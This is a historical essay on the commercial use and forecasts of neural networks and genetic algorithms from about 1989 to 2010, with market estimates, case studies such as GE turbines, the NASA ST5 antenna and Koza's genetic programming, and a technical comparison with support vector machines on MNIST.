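In 1989, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, the previous December, government and airline officials placed high hopes in a bomb detector from Science Applications International Corp. (SAIC) of San Diego. A conveyor belt carried each suitcase through a field of slow neutrons, which made any nitrogen inside give off characteristic gamma rays, as SAIC's chief scientist explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Detection Firm Sees a Sales Boom*. Commercial and military explosives contain nitrogen, but so do wool and leather, so the machine had to do more than detect it. SAIC's patent, *Multi-sensor explosive detection system*, covers the use of a neural network to interpret the signals from an array of detectors.

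SAIC had first tried linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that combines measurements the way a single threshold unit does. It therefore works poorly when the meaning of a reading depends on the size of the bag. According to COMAP's teaching text *Neural Networks*, staff had to sort the luggage by size and set the machine for each group. With a deadline approaching, SAIC switched to a backpropagation network, which was faster and more efficient. Shea and Lin (1989) compared the two methods on field-test data and found that the network did better over a substantial range, though not everywhere.

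The network was a success by the standard of Feynman's third question, since it had beaten an established technique at the same job, but the machine built around it was not. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by November 1991 the Federal Aviation Administration had scrapped a plan to buy as many as 150 of the machines at $1.1 million each, and airports had stopped regularly using four of the six already installed. The full order would have been worth $165 million, more than Stewart's estimate of the whole market for neural network products that year. Most of that money would have paid for neutron sources, detectors and conveyor belts. Sales totals for neural networks can therefore depend heavily on whether they include the whole machine or only the network inside.

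### Factories, hospitals and homes

According to Kappen and colleagues, the largest group of applications that European suppliers offered was in control, monitoring and modelling, mostly in production. *Neural Networks and their Applications in Industry* (Sarma and Sarma, 2000) describes how a large American carmaker used a network to inspect paintwork, which people had previously done by eye. The carmaker reflected a laser off each body panel onto a screen, and the network graded the scattered light. In medicine, the commercial product Papnet used a network to help screen cervical smears for cancer. The evidence for household appliances is weaker. SIENA learned that some major manufacturers were interested in adding neural components, but could not quote any details, and participants in the 1994 workshop still spoke of the "smart house" as a future development.

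The US Navy tested a different kind of monitoring, which needed no examples of faults. Mark Gluck of Rutgers University trained a network on vibrations from healthy helicopter gearboxes. The network learned to compress each vibration pattern into a smaller number of units and then reproduce it. It could do this well only for patterns like those in training, so a poor reproduction suggested a fault. The network indicated a problem on a Marine Corps helicopter whose data had puzzled analysts, and engineers then found three possibly serious gear faults that the crew had missed. The system was still being tested and was not yet in paid use.

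### How many users and how much money

Published reports are a poor guide to the number of working systems. Wiggins, Engquist and Looper (1992) noted in *Neural Network Applications*, a review for the US Air Force, that the proceedings of three annual conferences described well over 100 new applications a year. Many of these were trials on a single data set, with no customer.

SIENA's researchers counted only working applications that made money. They collected about 150 and published detailed accounts of 65, having rejected many others as prototypes or marketing hype. The difference between interest and use was especially clear in Britain, where about 5,000 companies had registered an interest with a government programme, but the researchers would say only that there were more than several hundred users.

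The survey identified about 175 suppliers. Its researchers thought this was at least 40% of those in Europe, which implies a total of at most about 440. They estimated that there were 10 to 20 users for every supplier, which suggests that between 1,750 and 8,800 organisations across Europe were using neural networks. Even the upper figure is a small fraction of European businesses.

Kappen and colleagues estimated annual sales in the European Union at 110 to 140 million ECU, or about $140 million to $178 million. They dated the figure to the end of 1995 in one place and to 1996 in another. They asked suppliers for their approximate turnover and scaled up the answers to allow for companies they had missed. They also estimated how many people worked on commercial neural networks and what it cost to employ them, and made a third estimate from their own knowledge of the trade. The figure excludes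 universities and government laboratories and depends on a good deal of extrapolation.

| Figure | Year | Area | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart's forecast | 1995 | Not stated | $1 billion |
| Frost and Sullivan's forecast | 1996 | World | $1.27 billion |
| SIENA's estimate | 1995 or 1996 | European Union | $140–178 million |
| Commerce Department's estimate, including fuzzy logic | 1993 | North America | $150 million |

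Frost and Sullivan's estimate could be right only if the rest of the world spent six to eight times as much as the European Union. That seems unlikely, even though the United States was ahead of Europe and Japan was active too. The two estimates can't be added to give a world total, because they cover different years and products and leave out Japan.

HNC's accounts also make the forecasts look too high. The company called itself the world leader in applying neural networks, yet its revenue in the first half of 1995 was $11 million. At that rate, it would have taken about 45 companies of its size to reach Stewart's $1 billion. HNC grew quickly. Its revenue was 50% higher in the first half of 1996, and HNC Software (1997) reported $13.8 million from licences and maintenance alone in the first quarter of 1997, up from $5.7 million a year earlier. But by then the company had begun buying other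 software companies.

Because of these purchases, counting all of HNC's later revenue as neural network sales would overstate those sales. In 1998, a merchandising system for retailers, a program for checking medical bills in insurance claims, and Falcon together brought in 49.2% of its revenue. Financial services, which included Falcon, accounted for only about a quarter.

Other sales and savings never appeared in the statistics. The Dutch multinationals AKZO and Shell developed applications in-house, and banks were reluctant to discuss theirs. Kappen and colleagues also expected that, once neural networks became routine, it would make less and less sense to speak of a separate market for them. No reliable world total exists for the 1990s, and a low sales figure does not rule out considerable use inside other products.

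### How well the networks performed

Success stories are weak evidence of how often neural networks beat simpler methods. Wiggins and colleagues gave particular weight to tests on artificial data, for which researchers can calculate the best possible score. In one, de Bollivier, Gallinari and Thiria combined waveforms, added noise, and used several methods to sort the results into three classes. They trained each method on 300 examples and tested it on 5,000 new ones. They repeated the test for some methods after adding 19 measurements that were pure noise.

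| Method | Correct with 21 measurements | Correct with 19 useless ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 74.0% | Not reported |
| Classification tree | 80.0% | Not reported |
| K-means | 82.0% | 53.2% |
| Learning vector quantisation | 82.7% | 53.2% |
| Backpropagation network | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Best possible | 86.0% | 86.0% |

In the first test, the backpropagation network clearly beat discriminant analysis but did no better than K-means, an older method that compares each new case with a set of typical ones. The network's advantage over K-means came from how it handled the useless measurements. K-means and learning vector quantisation, another neural method, give every measurement equal importance, but a backpropagation network can learn to ignore a measurement by giving it small weights. This was an advantage in business, where people often don't know in advance which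 records matter. On clean data with well-chosen measurements, a company might have gained little by switching from K-means.

### Why use stayed narrow

Davis wrote in 1995 that neural networks were powerful and in extensive use, but that "they have not yet revolutionized human/computer interfaces and intelligent computing". He thought the field was perhaps in early adolescence. Ten years earlier, he had predicted in the same journal that realistic models of the brain's learning networks were close. Even after HNC's sale in 2002, TechNewsWorld's *Neural-Network Technology Moves into the Mainstream* described the technology as only beginning to gain appeal.

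Many businesses lacked suitable data. Two directors of Recognition Research, a British supplier, told Tech Monitor that banks generally had enough good records to train a network but retailers did not. They also advised customers to look for tasks where an improvement of 5% to 10% would cover the cost of the project, which ruled out companies whose operations were too small.

Expertise was scarce as well. SIENA's researchers found that applying a network still took much more skill and testing than using standard statistics, and that people often regarded it as an art. Large firms could hire specialists, but many small ones hesitated to begin. In Spain and Portugal, suppliers with yearly neural network sales of about 150,000 ECU had fewer than five experts each. Most of these suppliers had started work around 1990 and sold little until 1994. Participants in the 1994 workshop said that people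 without the necessary skill had tried networks on hard problems, failed, and blamed the technology.

Even a network that worked could be hard to trust. Its knowledge lay in its weights, and engineers trained to build explicit models were wary of a "black box". HNC addressed this by adding reason codes to each fraud score, which identified the inputs that had contributed most. Sarma and Sarma wrote in 2000 that such techniques had largely overcome the objection. That was probably true for fraud analysts, who needed to know where to look before they phoned a customer, but it was less true for anyone who needed assurance about how a network would behave in new situations, since a list of important inputs doesn't provide that.

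Several companies built special chips that were supposed to widen the market. The Ni1000, which Intel and Nestor developed with US defence money, stored up to 1,024 typical patterns and compared each new input with them in parallel, classifying about 33,000 inputs a second. Its developers expected it to read 5,000 to 10,000 handwritten characters a second, against about 30 for a fast version of Intel's ordinary 486 processor. Analogue chips were expected to use very little power, but Davis noted that they were hard to mass-produce and to keep working at different temperatures and voltages.

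The Ni1000 chip was much faster than ordinary processors, but few customers needed the extra speed. An ordinary processor could read 30 characters a second, or more than 100,000 an hour. HNC's engineers wrote their fraud detector in C, a common programming language, and ran it on an IBM mainframe, a type of computer that large banks already had. Ordinary processors also became faster every year and could run any kind of network, while a special chip suited only certain designs. By 2000, a laptop was enough for neural computing, according to Sarma and Sarma, but they found that most industries still believed it required expensive special hardware.

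## Genetic algorithms from 1975 to 2010: forecasts and uses

Most forecasts for genetic algorithms came from the researchers who developed them, or from journalists who had talked to those researchers. They predicted what the method would one day design or solve, but rarely gave a year and said almost nothing about sales or numbers of users, so their forecasts are harder to score than those for neural networks. Engineers used the method on jet engines, factory schedules and a spacecraft antenna, but in 2010 it was still a tool for specialists.

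### What its developers expected

Holland's 1975 book had little effect on industry until faster computers arrived in the late 1980s. One early commercial product was Evolver, a spreadsheet add-on from the Seattle company Axcelis that used a genetic algorithm to find answers to business questions. The New York Times' *What's the Best Answer?* (1990) gave the example of deciding how much lemonade to make for a stand when the weather and the passing traffic are hard to predict. The newspaper reported that some computer scientists thought such software would solve a wide variety of problems that traditional mathematics could not.

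Like DARPA's advisers, Holland hoped that better hardware would bring progress. He and his colleagues had evolved systems of up to 8,000 if-then rules, whereas a large animal species that is not endangered may have millions of members. Holland expected parallel computers to close some of that gap, since each processor could handle one string. He thought the evolved systems would be capable of "remarkably complex behavior" but did not say when.

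David Goldberg of the University of Illinois, who had studied under Holland, wrote the field's standard textbook in 1989. In his mid-1990s talk *From Competence to Efficiency*, he divided the method's history into eras, ending with a "Golden Age of Automated Innovation" that would begin in "20xx". Goldberg (1999) made bolder predictions in *Genetic and Evolutionary Algorithms in the Real World*. He predicted that improved genetic algorithms would become an ordinary part of corporate problem solving, and that companies' success would depend partly on how quickly they mastered them. He also expected "creative" algorithms that carry ideas from one field to another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil paired genetic algorithms with neural networks in his forecasts of the same year.

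J. David Schaffer of the electronics company Philips looked furthest ahead. He told U.S. News & World Report in *Touched by nature* (1998) that evolutionary methods would have touched every area of engineering by the middle of the 21st century.

### The schema theorem

Much of this confidence rested on a theorem about schemata in Holland's 1975 book. A schema is a pattern of bits in which any position can be left open, marked here by #. The string 11011001 fits 11###### and 1######1, among others. It fits 2⁸ = 256 schemata in all, because each of the eight positions can hold either the string's own bit or #. Scoring one string therefore yields a little evidence about 256 patterns at once. Holland called this implicit parallelism and considered it the method's "central advantage over other problem-solving processes".

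The theorem sets a lower limit on how many strings will fit a given schema in the next generation:

*N*′ ≥ *N* × (*f* / *F*) × (1 − *c* × *d* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *μ*)^*k*

Here *N* is the number of strings that fit the schema now, and *N*′ is the number expected to fit it in the next generation. *f* is the average fitness of the strings that fit it now, and *F* is the average fitness of the whole population. Parents cross over with probability *c*, and each bit mutates with probability *μ*. The strings are *L* bits long, the schema has *k* fixed bits, and *d* is the distance between the first and last fixed bits.

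Take strings of six bits, a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation probability of 0.001. Suppose 20 strings fit a schema and are on average 20% fitter than the population. For the schema 10####, whose fixed bits are neighbours, the limit is

20 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 1/5) × 0.999² ≈ 20.6

For 1####1, whose fixed bits are at opposite ends, it is

20 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 5/5) × 0.999² ≈ 7.2

The compact pattern should spread, while crossover may break up the long one. Many researchers concluded that a genetic algorithm finds short, fit patterns, multiplies them exponentially and joins them into ever better solutions, an idea called the building-block hypothesis. Combined with implicit parallelism, this seemed to mean that genetic algorithms could search efficiently on almost any problem.

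The theorem doesn't establish the part about joining. Crossover appears in the formula only as a loss, so the guaranteed growth is greatest when parents never cross over. The formula also covers only one generation. As fit strings spread, *F* rises and their advantage shrinks. After a few generations, the strings that match a schema are often close relatives, so their average fitness is a poor guide to the schema as a whole. John Grefenstette and others raised such objections from the late 1980s.

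An experiment by some of the method's own supporters did more damage. Stephanie Forrest, Holland and Mitchell designed a problem that should have suited crossover perfectly, and Mitchell describes it in her textbook. Each string had 64 bits, divided into eight blocks, and scored points for each block made up entirely of 1s. They compared the genetic algorithm with a simple hill climber, which flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of about 61,000 evaluations to find the best string, and the hill climber needed about 6,200. When a string completed one block, its descendants took over the population and spread its wrong bits in the other blocks.

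The experimenters still defended crossover. They calculated that an idealised genetic algorithm, one that kept every finished block and lost nothing to such hitchhiking, would beat the hill climber by a factor roughly equal to the number of blocks. Goldberg also defended crossover, but he argued that success required more than the growth of building blocks. The designer also had to ensure that the population contained enough of them and that the algorithm chose correctly between them and mixed them well. He accepted that simple genetic algorithms were "severely limited" because they mixed badly. His group therefore developed versions that learn which bits belong together, and he reported that these could solve hard problems in a number of evaluations that grows no faster than the square of the number of variables. Later theorists, including Christopher Stephens and Riccardo Poli, replaced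 Holland's inequality with exact equations that also count the patterns crossover creates.

These replies repair the theory but give up its original promise. A user now had to hope that the problem contained building blocks and that the algorithm could identify them. Goldberg conceded in 1999 that the improved versions were not yet well integrated into practice.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published a more general objection in 1997, the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns procedures that look for a good solution by trying candidates from a finite set and seeing only their scores. For any two such procedures, A and B,

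Σ P(*y* | *g*, *m*, A) = Σ P(*y* | *g*, *m*, B)

where *m* is the number of different candidates tried, *y* is the sequence of scores they receive, and the sum runs over every possible way *g* of assigning scores to candidates. Averaged over all conceivable problems, then, no procedure beats any other, including blind guessing.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. A procedure that tries two candidates finds a 1 in six of the eight problems, no matter which two it tries or how it uses the first score to choose the second. The first score carries no information about the others because every combination of scores occurs equally often.

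Genetic algorithms may still be useful in engineering despite the theorem, because engineers don't meet all conceivable problems equally often. In most of those problems, similar candidates have unrelated scores, whereas a tiny change to a real turbine's blade doesn't make its efficiency jump at random. The theorem applies equally to rivals such as hill climbing, so it is no reason to prefer them. It also leaves out the time each evaluation takes, and it doesn't cover backpropagation, which calculates slopes from the network's structure and so uses more information than scores alone.

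The theorem refuted the idea of a search method that is best for everything, but it does not undermine Goldberg's practical case for a single broad method. He argued that a company might save money by learning one adequate method instead of many specialised ones, and that it could keep its existing simulations unchanged because a genetic algorithm needs only their results.

### Engines, girders and tractors

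In the best-known early success, General Electric and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used a genetic algorithm to design a turbine for an airliner's engine. According to Holland, the design had at least 100 variables and more than 10³⁸⁷ possible combinations, and it had to satisfy about 50 constraints. A workstation took 30 seconds to simulate one candidate.

In a fairly typical case, an engineer working alone reached a satisfactory design in about eight weeks. An engineer using an expert system achieved twice the improvement in less than a day. The expert system then got stuck, because further progress required changing many variables together. An engineer who used its designs as the starting population of a genetic algorithm achieved, in two days, three times the improvement of the engineer working alone. At 30 seconds per design, a single workstation could have tested at most 5,760 designs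 in that time.

This is a good answer to Feynman's question about competing techniques, though it comes from one case and the genetic algorithm could build on the expert system's work. Holland advised engineers to combine the method with standard ones whenever small changes to a few variables could still improve a design. According to U.S. News & World Report, by 1998 Boeing's 777 was flying with a General Electric engine whose turbine geometry had evolved in a computer.

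The magazine also described the work of Andrew Keane at the University of Southampton, who tried to improve NASA's design for a girder that astronauts had assembled in space in 1985. Over several days, eleven workstations tested 4,500 designs across 15 generations. The result was lumpy and irregular, rather like a leg bone, and tests on models confirmed that it suppressed vibration better than girders designed by people. The satellite maker Matra Marconi Space hired Keane's group in 1997 to help design a platform for an orbiting telescope.

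Scheduling was a more routine use. Deere & Co. offered so many options on its agricultural machinery that its products came in millions of variants, and six of its factories had to decide each day which orders to build and when. Supervisors typed the list of orders into an ordinary PC, and a genetic algorithm produced a schedule within a few hours. *U.S. News* called these schedules consistently more efficient than anything a person could have worked out, but gave no figure for the savings. Deere's continued use of the method in six factories is stronger evidence that it worked than the magazine's description.

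The same article counted the drug company Eli Lilly among the users of the new evolution. But Lilly's researchers were shuffling and selecting actual DNA to obtain better proteins, which is laboratory evolution rather than a genetic algorithm. Counting this work would overstate how widely genetic algorithms had spread.

### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, consisted of three satellites about half a metre across. They needed small antennas that worked at two frequencies and over a wide range of angles. Linden, Hornby and colleagues encoded each candidate as a short program for bending a wire. One command added a segment of a given length, and others changed the direction of the next segment. A simulator then calculated the antenna's performance. The fitness score was the product of three penalties, including one for a poor electrical match and one for a weak signal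 at the required angles, and the algorithm looked for the lowest score.

The first successful antenna design had four identical arms. During its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work straight overhead, where a symmetrical four-armed design has a blind spot. The engineers restricted the search to a single unbranched arm, changed the fitness function, and had a new prototype within a month. It looked like a bent paper clip, and on March 22, 2006, it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

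A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas was 38% efficient, a pair with one of each kind was 80% efficient, and a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient. At least some of these measurements used a different evolved design from the one that flew. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with about five for the contractor's. This saving was modest, and the ability to redesign the antenna quickly after a change of plan may have been more valuable.

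### Koza's invention machine

John Koza of Stanford University had made a fortune from scratch-off lottery tickets and spent part of it on computers. He developed genetic programming, which breeds computer programs instead of strings of bits. A program can contain instructions for building something, such as an electrical circuit, so the method can determine the number of parts and their connections as well as their sizes.

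The press expected a great deal from genetic programming in 2001. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) reported only "a few high-end engineering design applications" so far, but Koza told the magazine that the work might eventually lead to automated "invention machines". The Sunday Times reported that Koza's computer had taken three days to recreate a radio tuner that IBM had just patented (reposted by Molloy, 2001, as *Darwinian genetic programming creates invention machine*). New Scientist announced that "human inventiveness has reached the end of the road" in its introduction to Matthews' *The ideas machine*, an article on Koza's work.

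Koza measured progress by counting "human-competitive" results. A result could qualify in any of eight ways, such as by matching a patented invention, being publishable as new science, or performing competitively in a contest against people or human-written programs. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* (2003) counted 36 and described such results as already routine. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) listed 76 and showed how the 28 from his own group between 1987 and 2002 were spread over five computers.

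| Computer | Years | Speed compared with the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP workstation | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

Koza concluded that results improve as computing power grows. He calculated that if capacity kept doubling every 18 months, a run that took 80 hours in his experiments would take about 48 minutes after ten years. At that rate, it would take about half a minute after twenty years. He therefore predicted a growing number of increasingly impressive results.

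His figures support the second half of this forecast better than the first. The results did become harder to achieve, progressing from toy problems to inventions patented in the 20th century, and then to six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001. The last were two new controllers for industrial machinery, which came from a 29-day run and were patented in 2005. But the number of results grew much more slowly than the speed of the computers. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and yielded the same number of results in roughly half the time. The worldwide list roughly doubled between 2003 and 2010, while computing power would have grown 25-fold at Koza's rate of doubling.

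The list is also a poor measure of use. None of its eight criteria requires anybody to adopt the result, and one entry is a program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 at robot soccer. According to the headline of *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine* (Keats, 2006), all the machine now needed was "a few worthy challenges". The need for suitable problems was perhaps a real constraint, because framing a problem so that a computer could evolve a solution was hard work, and faster processors did little to shorten it.

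### Why the method stayed specialised

Cheaper computing helped neural networks far more than genetic algorithms, because backpropagation gives a correction for every weight, while a fitness test gives only one score. A forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes about two of each, one to carry the error signals back and one to compute the corrections. Getting all the corrections therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three evaluations of the network, however large it is.

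To get the same corrections from scores alone, a program would have to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and re-evaluate the network each time. The table compares the two approaches for one training example on a computer that performs a billion multiplications and additions per second.

| | 1,000 weights | 1 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
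| All corrections by backpropagation | 3 microseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| All corrections from scores alone | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
| Ratio | about 330 | about 330,000 |

The comparison is a little unfair, since a genetic algorithm can change all the weights at random and keep the changes that help, without measuring the effect of each weight. But with many weights, almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the direction in which the error falls fastest. With 1,000 weights, the best of 100 small random changes gives on average about 8% of the improvement of a gradient step of the same length. With a million weights, it gives about 0.25%. Finding that change also takes 100 evaluations, while backpropagation uses the equivalent of three.

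Crossover works badly on neural networks, which limits how much of the difference it can make up. Suppose two good networks each have one hidden unit that detects vertical strokes and one that detects horizontal strokes, but in opposite orders. Swapping their second units produces one offspring with two vertical detectors and another with two horizontal detectors, both worse than their parents.

Goldberg measured how many evaluations a simple genetic algorithm needed on one test function, with strings of 20 to 200 bits. The number rose as the string length to the power of 1.7 or 2.3, depending on the selection method. If that trend continued, strings a thousand times as long would need about 126,000 or 8 million times as many evaluations. Goldberg used such results to argue for better algorithms, and warned practitioners who ignored the theory that they faced "a life of diddling" with codes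 and settings.

A genetic algorithm can still make progress when there is no gradient for backpropagation to follow. Some problems have no gradient because their choices are discrete. A factory schedules whole tractors, and a circuit either has an extra capacitor or it doesn't. Many simulators return a score without any slopes, and some scores change in jumps. Koza added that the method suits problems where the shape of the solution is unknown, an approximate answer is acceptable, and a good simulator exists. The antenna fits this description well.

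Genetic algorithms had competition even on such problems. Engineers could schedule factories with integer programming or with simulated annealing, a kind of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. Since the late 1980s, aerodynamics researchers had been learning to calculate slopes through the simulation itself, which let gradient methods compete in one of the fields best suited to genetic algorithms. Good simulators were also expensive, and Koza found that for most of his results they used more computer time than the evolution did. Genetic algorithms were therefore most attractive to organisations that already owned a simulator, could wait hours or days for an answer, and valued a small improvement highly. Few organisations other than aircraft makers and space agencies fit that description.

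### The four measures in 2010

The first paid uses of genetic algorithms came at about the same time as the forecasts about them. Axcelis was selling Evolver in 1990, and General Electric was designing turbines with genetic algorithms by 1992.

Sales are much harder to judge because no reliable total appears to exist, partly because companies such as Deere ran genetic algorithms in-house and others bought them as one feature of a larger engineering package. Nothing suggests that the market was as large as the one forecasters had imagined for neural networks.

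A genetic algorithm could do nearly all of one narrow task, such as drawing up the daily schedule in a Deere factory, but the method's share of engineering design as a whole was small. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, an essay for a volume in Holland's honour, concluded that genetic algorithms had ended up with "only a modest role as design tools in science and engineering". The same year, Goldberg predicted that they would become an everyday business tool. In 2010, Toffoli's description was still more accurate than Goldberg's prediction, and researchers had yet to combine evolutionary search with deep learning on a large scale.

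The number of people who used genetic algorithms depends heavily on whether indirect users count. Those who ran the algorithms themselves were mostly engineers and researchers, but millions of passengers had flown on planes with turbines that a genetic algorithm helped to design. That algorithm ran only before General Electric built the engines, whereas a bank's neural network ran every time a customer used a card.

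## Why researchers turned away from neural networks, 1995 to 2006

Most forecasters of the early 1990s expected too much of neural networks too soon, but from about 1995 many specialists in machine learning expected too little of them. In 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey, made two bets on the prospects of neural networks. Jackel headed the research group behind the cheque-reading networks. Vapnik, who worked in the same group, was the leading advocate of a rival method, the support vector machine.

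Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 papers on backpropagation, described the bets in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets, with a theory that stated the conditions for success and put bounds on the error. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but added that he would also win if he worked out the theory himself. He then bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

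In the first bet, both men took for granted that the networks worked. They disagreed about whether a method that nobody could explain had a future.

### The technical objections

The most serious objection concerned networks with many layers. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by *o* × (1 − *o*) at each layer of logistic units, and this factor is never more than 0.25, its value when *o* is 0.5. If the weights are set aside, ten layers pass back at most

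0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one millionth of the signal. This is the problem of vanishing gradients. The layers nearest the input hardly learn and stay close to their random starting weights, so the later layers have to work with whatever those random weights produce.

The weights also affect how much of the signal is lost. If each layer has *n* units and the weights are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, a layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by at most about *σ*√*n* / 4. With 100 units and a standard deviation of 0.05, that is 0.125, and ten layers leave about a billionth of the signal. A standard deviation of 0.4 would raise this limit to about 1, but larger weights also push the units towards 0 or 1, where the slope is smaller (0.09 at an output of 0.9).

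Recurrent networks, which feed their activity at one step of a sequence back in at the next, had the same trouble because each step acts like another layer. Hinton found them the most disappointing use of backpropagation because he thought they were perhaps the most exciting one.

Gradient descent could also stop in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby settings of the weights but not the lowest possible. A network with hidden units is bound to have many minima. Exchanging two hidden units, together with their weights, doesn't change the output, so a layer of ten has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. These are harmless because they are all equally good. Researchers worried about the worse minima because they couldn't tell whether a disappointing network was stuck in one. *Deep Neural Networks* (Bochman, 2017), a set of notes on Hinton's course, records the view that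 local optima are often quite good but, in deep networks, far from the best.

Researchers also had to choose the number of layers and units, the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and how fast to reduce it, and often several other refinements. Trying every combination of four values for each of five settings would take 4⁵ = 1,024 training runs. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote that research had slowed because people believed good results required "arcane black magic".

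### What support vector machines offered

Vapnik's method came with a theory of overfitting called statistical learning theory. It originated in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s with the support vector machine, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008). The theory measures how flexible a type of classifier is by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the classifier can divide into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points in all eight ways if they are not in a row, but no set of four points can be divided in every way. If the four points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, which is the "exclusive or" problem again. The VC dimension of a straight line in a plane is therefore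 3.

One of Vapnik's bounds says that, with probability 1 − *η*,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(*h* (ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/*η*)) / *n*]

where *h* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.06 for the straight line, so the error on new cases is at most six percentage points higher than in training. If *h* is 10,000, the term is 1.3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Neural networks do have bounds of this kind, but a large network's VC dimension was usually too high for the bound to be useful.

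A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest empty band around it. *Machine Learning: Progress and Prospects* (2025), written in 1996, credits Vapnik with estimates that relate the VC dimension to the width of this band. A wide band keeps the VC dimension low even when each example has thousands of measurements.

Suppose a machine works when its temperature is within one degree of the ideal and fails when it is two degrees too hot or too cold.

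| Degrees from the ideal (*x*) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (*x*²) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Result | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

No single cut along the first row separates failures from successes. But if each reading is plotted as a point with coordinates *x* and *x*², the straight line *x*² = 2.5 separates them, running through the middle of an empty band from 1 to 4. The four points on the edges of the band are the support vectors. Removing the reading at 0 would not move the line.

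To find the boundary, a program looks for weights *w* and an offset *b* that

minimise ½‖*w*‖², subject to *c*ᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example *i*

Here *x*ᵢ holds the coordinates of an example, and *c*ᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The band is 2/‖*w*‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest band. In the example, *w* is (0, 2/3), *b* is −5/3 and the width is 3. DIMACS's *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition* contrasts this quadratic problem with the non-convex problem of training a neural network. A quadratic problem of this kind is shaped like a single bowl, with no local minima above the lowest point, so two laboratories that use the same data and settings get the same answer.

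The extra coordinates could have been very expensive. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels and 307,720 different products of two pixels. But the calculation needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of examples, and a function called a kernel can compute it from the original pixels. Multiplying two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and squaring the total gives the same similarity as comparing all 307,720 products, suitably scaled. For products of four pixels, of which there are about 16 billion, the program raises the total to the fourth power instead. It classifies a new case *x* by the sign of

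Σ *α*ᵢ *c*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*

where *k* is the kernel and *α*ᵢ, the importance of training example *i*, is zero for every example that is not a support vector.

Real classes often overlap, so a practical version lets some examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes them. The user mainly has to choose the kernel and the size of the penalty. Hinton acknowledged that support vector machines worked well, took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. The 1996 text already reported trials in speech and face recognition, tomography and medical diagnosis, and described "very strong generalisation abilities". Its author was a colleague of Vapnik's, but the enthusiasm lasted, and by 2008, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the method was a standard tool in fields from computer vision to computational biology.

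Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in Jackel's group, was less impressed. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said he had once got into trouble for calling such methods "glorified template matching". A support vector machine compares a new image with stored ones and learns only how much each comparison counts. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, it no longer overlaps the stored stroke, and a kernel that multiplies pixels gives a similarity of zero. The machine needs more examples to cover the new position, whereas a convolutional network applies the same stroke detector everywhere. LeCun considered guarantees against overfitting less important than the ability to compute complicated functions with little computation.

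### Error rates on handwritten digits

Handwriting recognition, a speciality of Bell Labs, allows a direct comparison. The MNIST collection has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Simard and colleagues at Microsoft compared their own results with published ones. Most of the researchers had added distorted copies of the training digits. Affine distortions shift, stretch, turn or slant the whole digit. Elastic distortions, which Simard and colleagues introduced, bend it irregularly, as small hand tremors might.

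| Method | Distortions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer, 1998 | Affine | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | Affine | 1.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, 2003 | Affine | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network, 1998 | Affine | 0.8% |
| Virtual support vector machine | Affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network, 2003 | Affine | 0.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, 2003 | Elastic | 0.7% |
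| Convolutional network, 2003 | Elastic | 0.4% |

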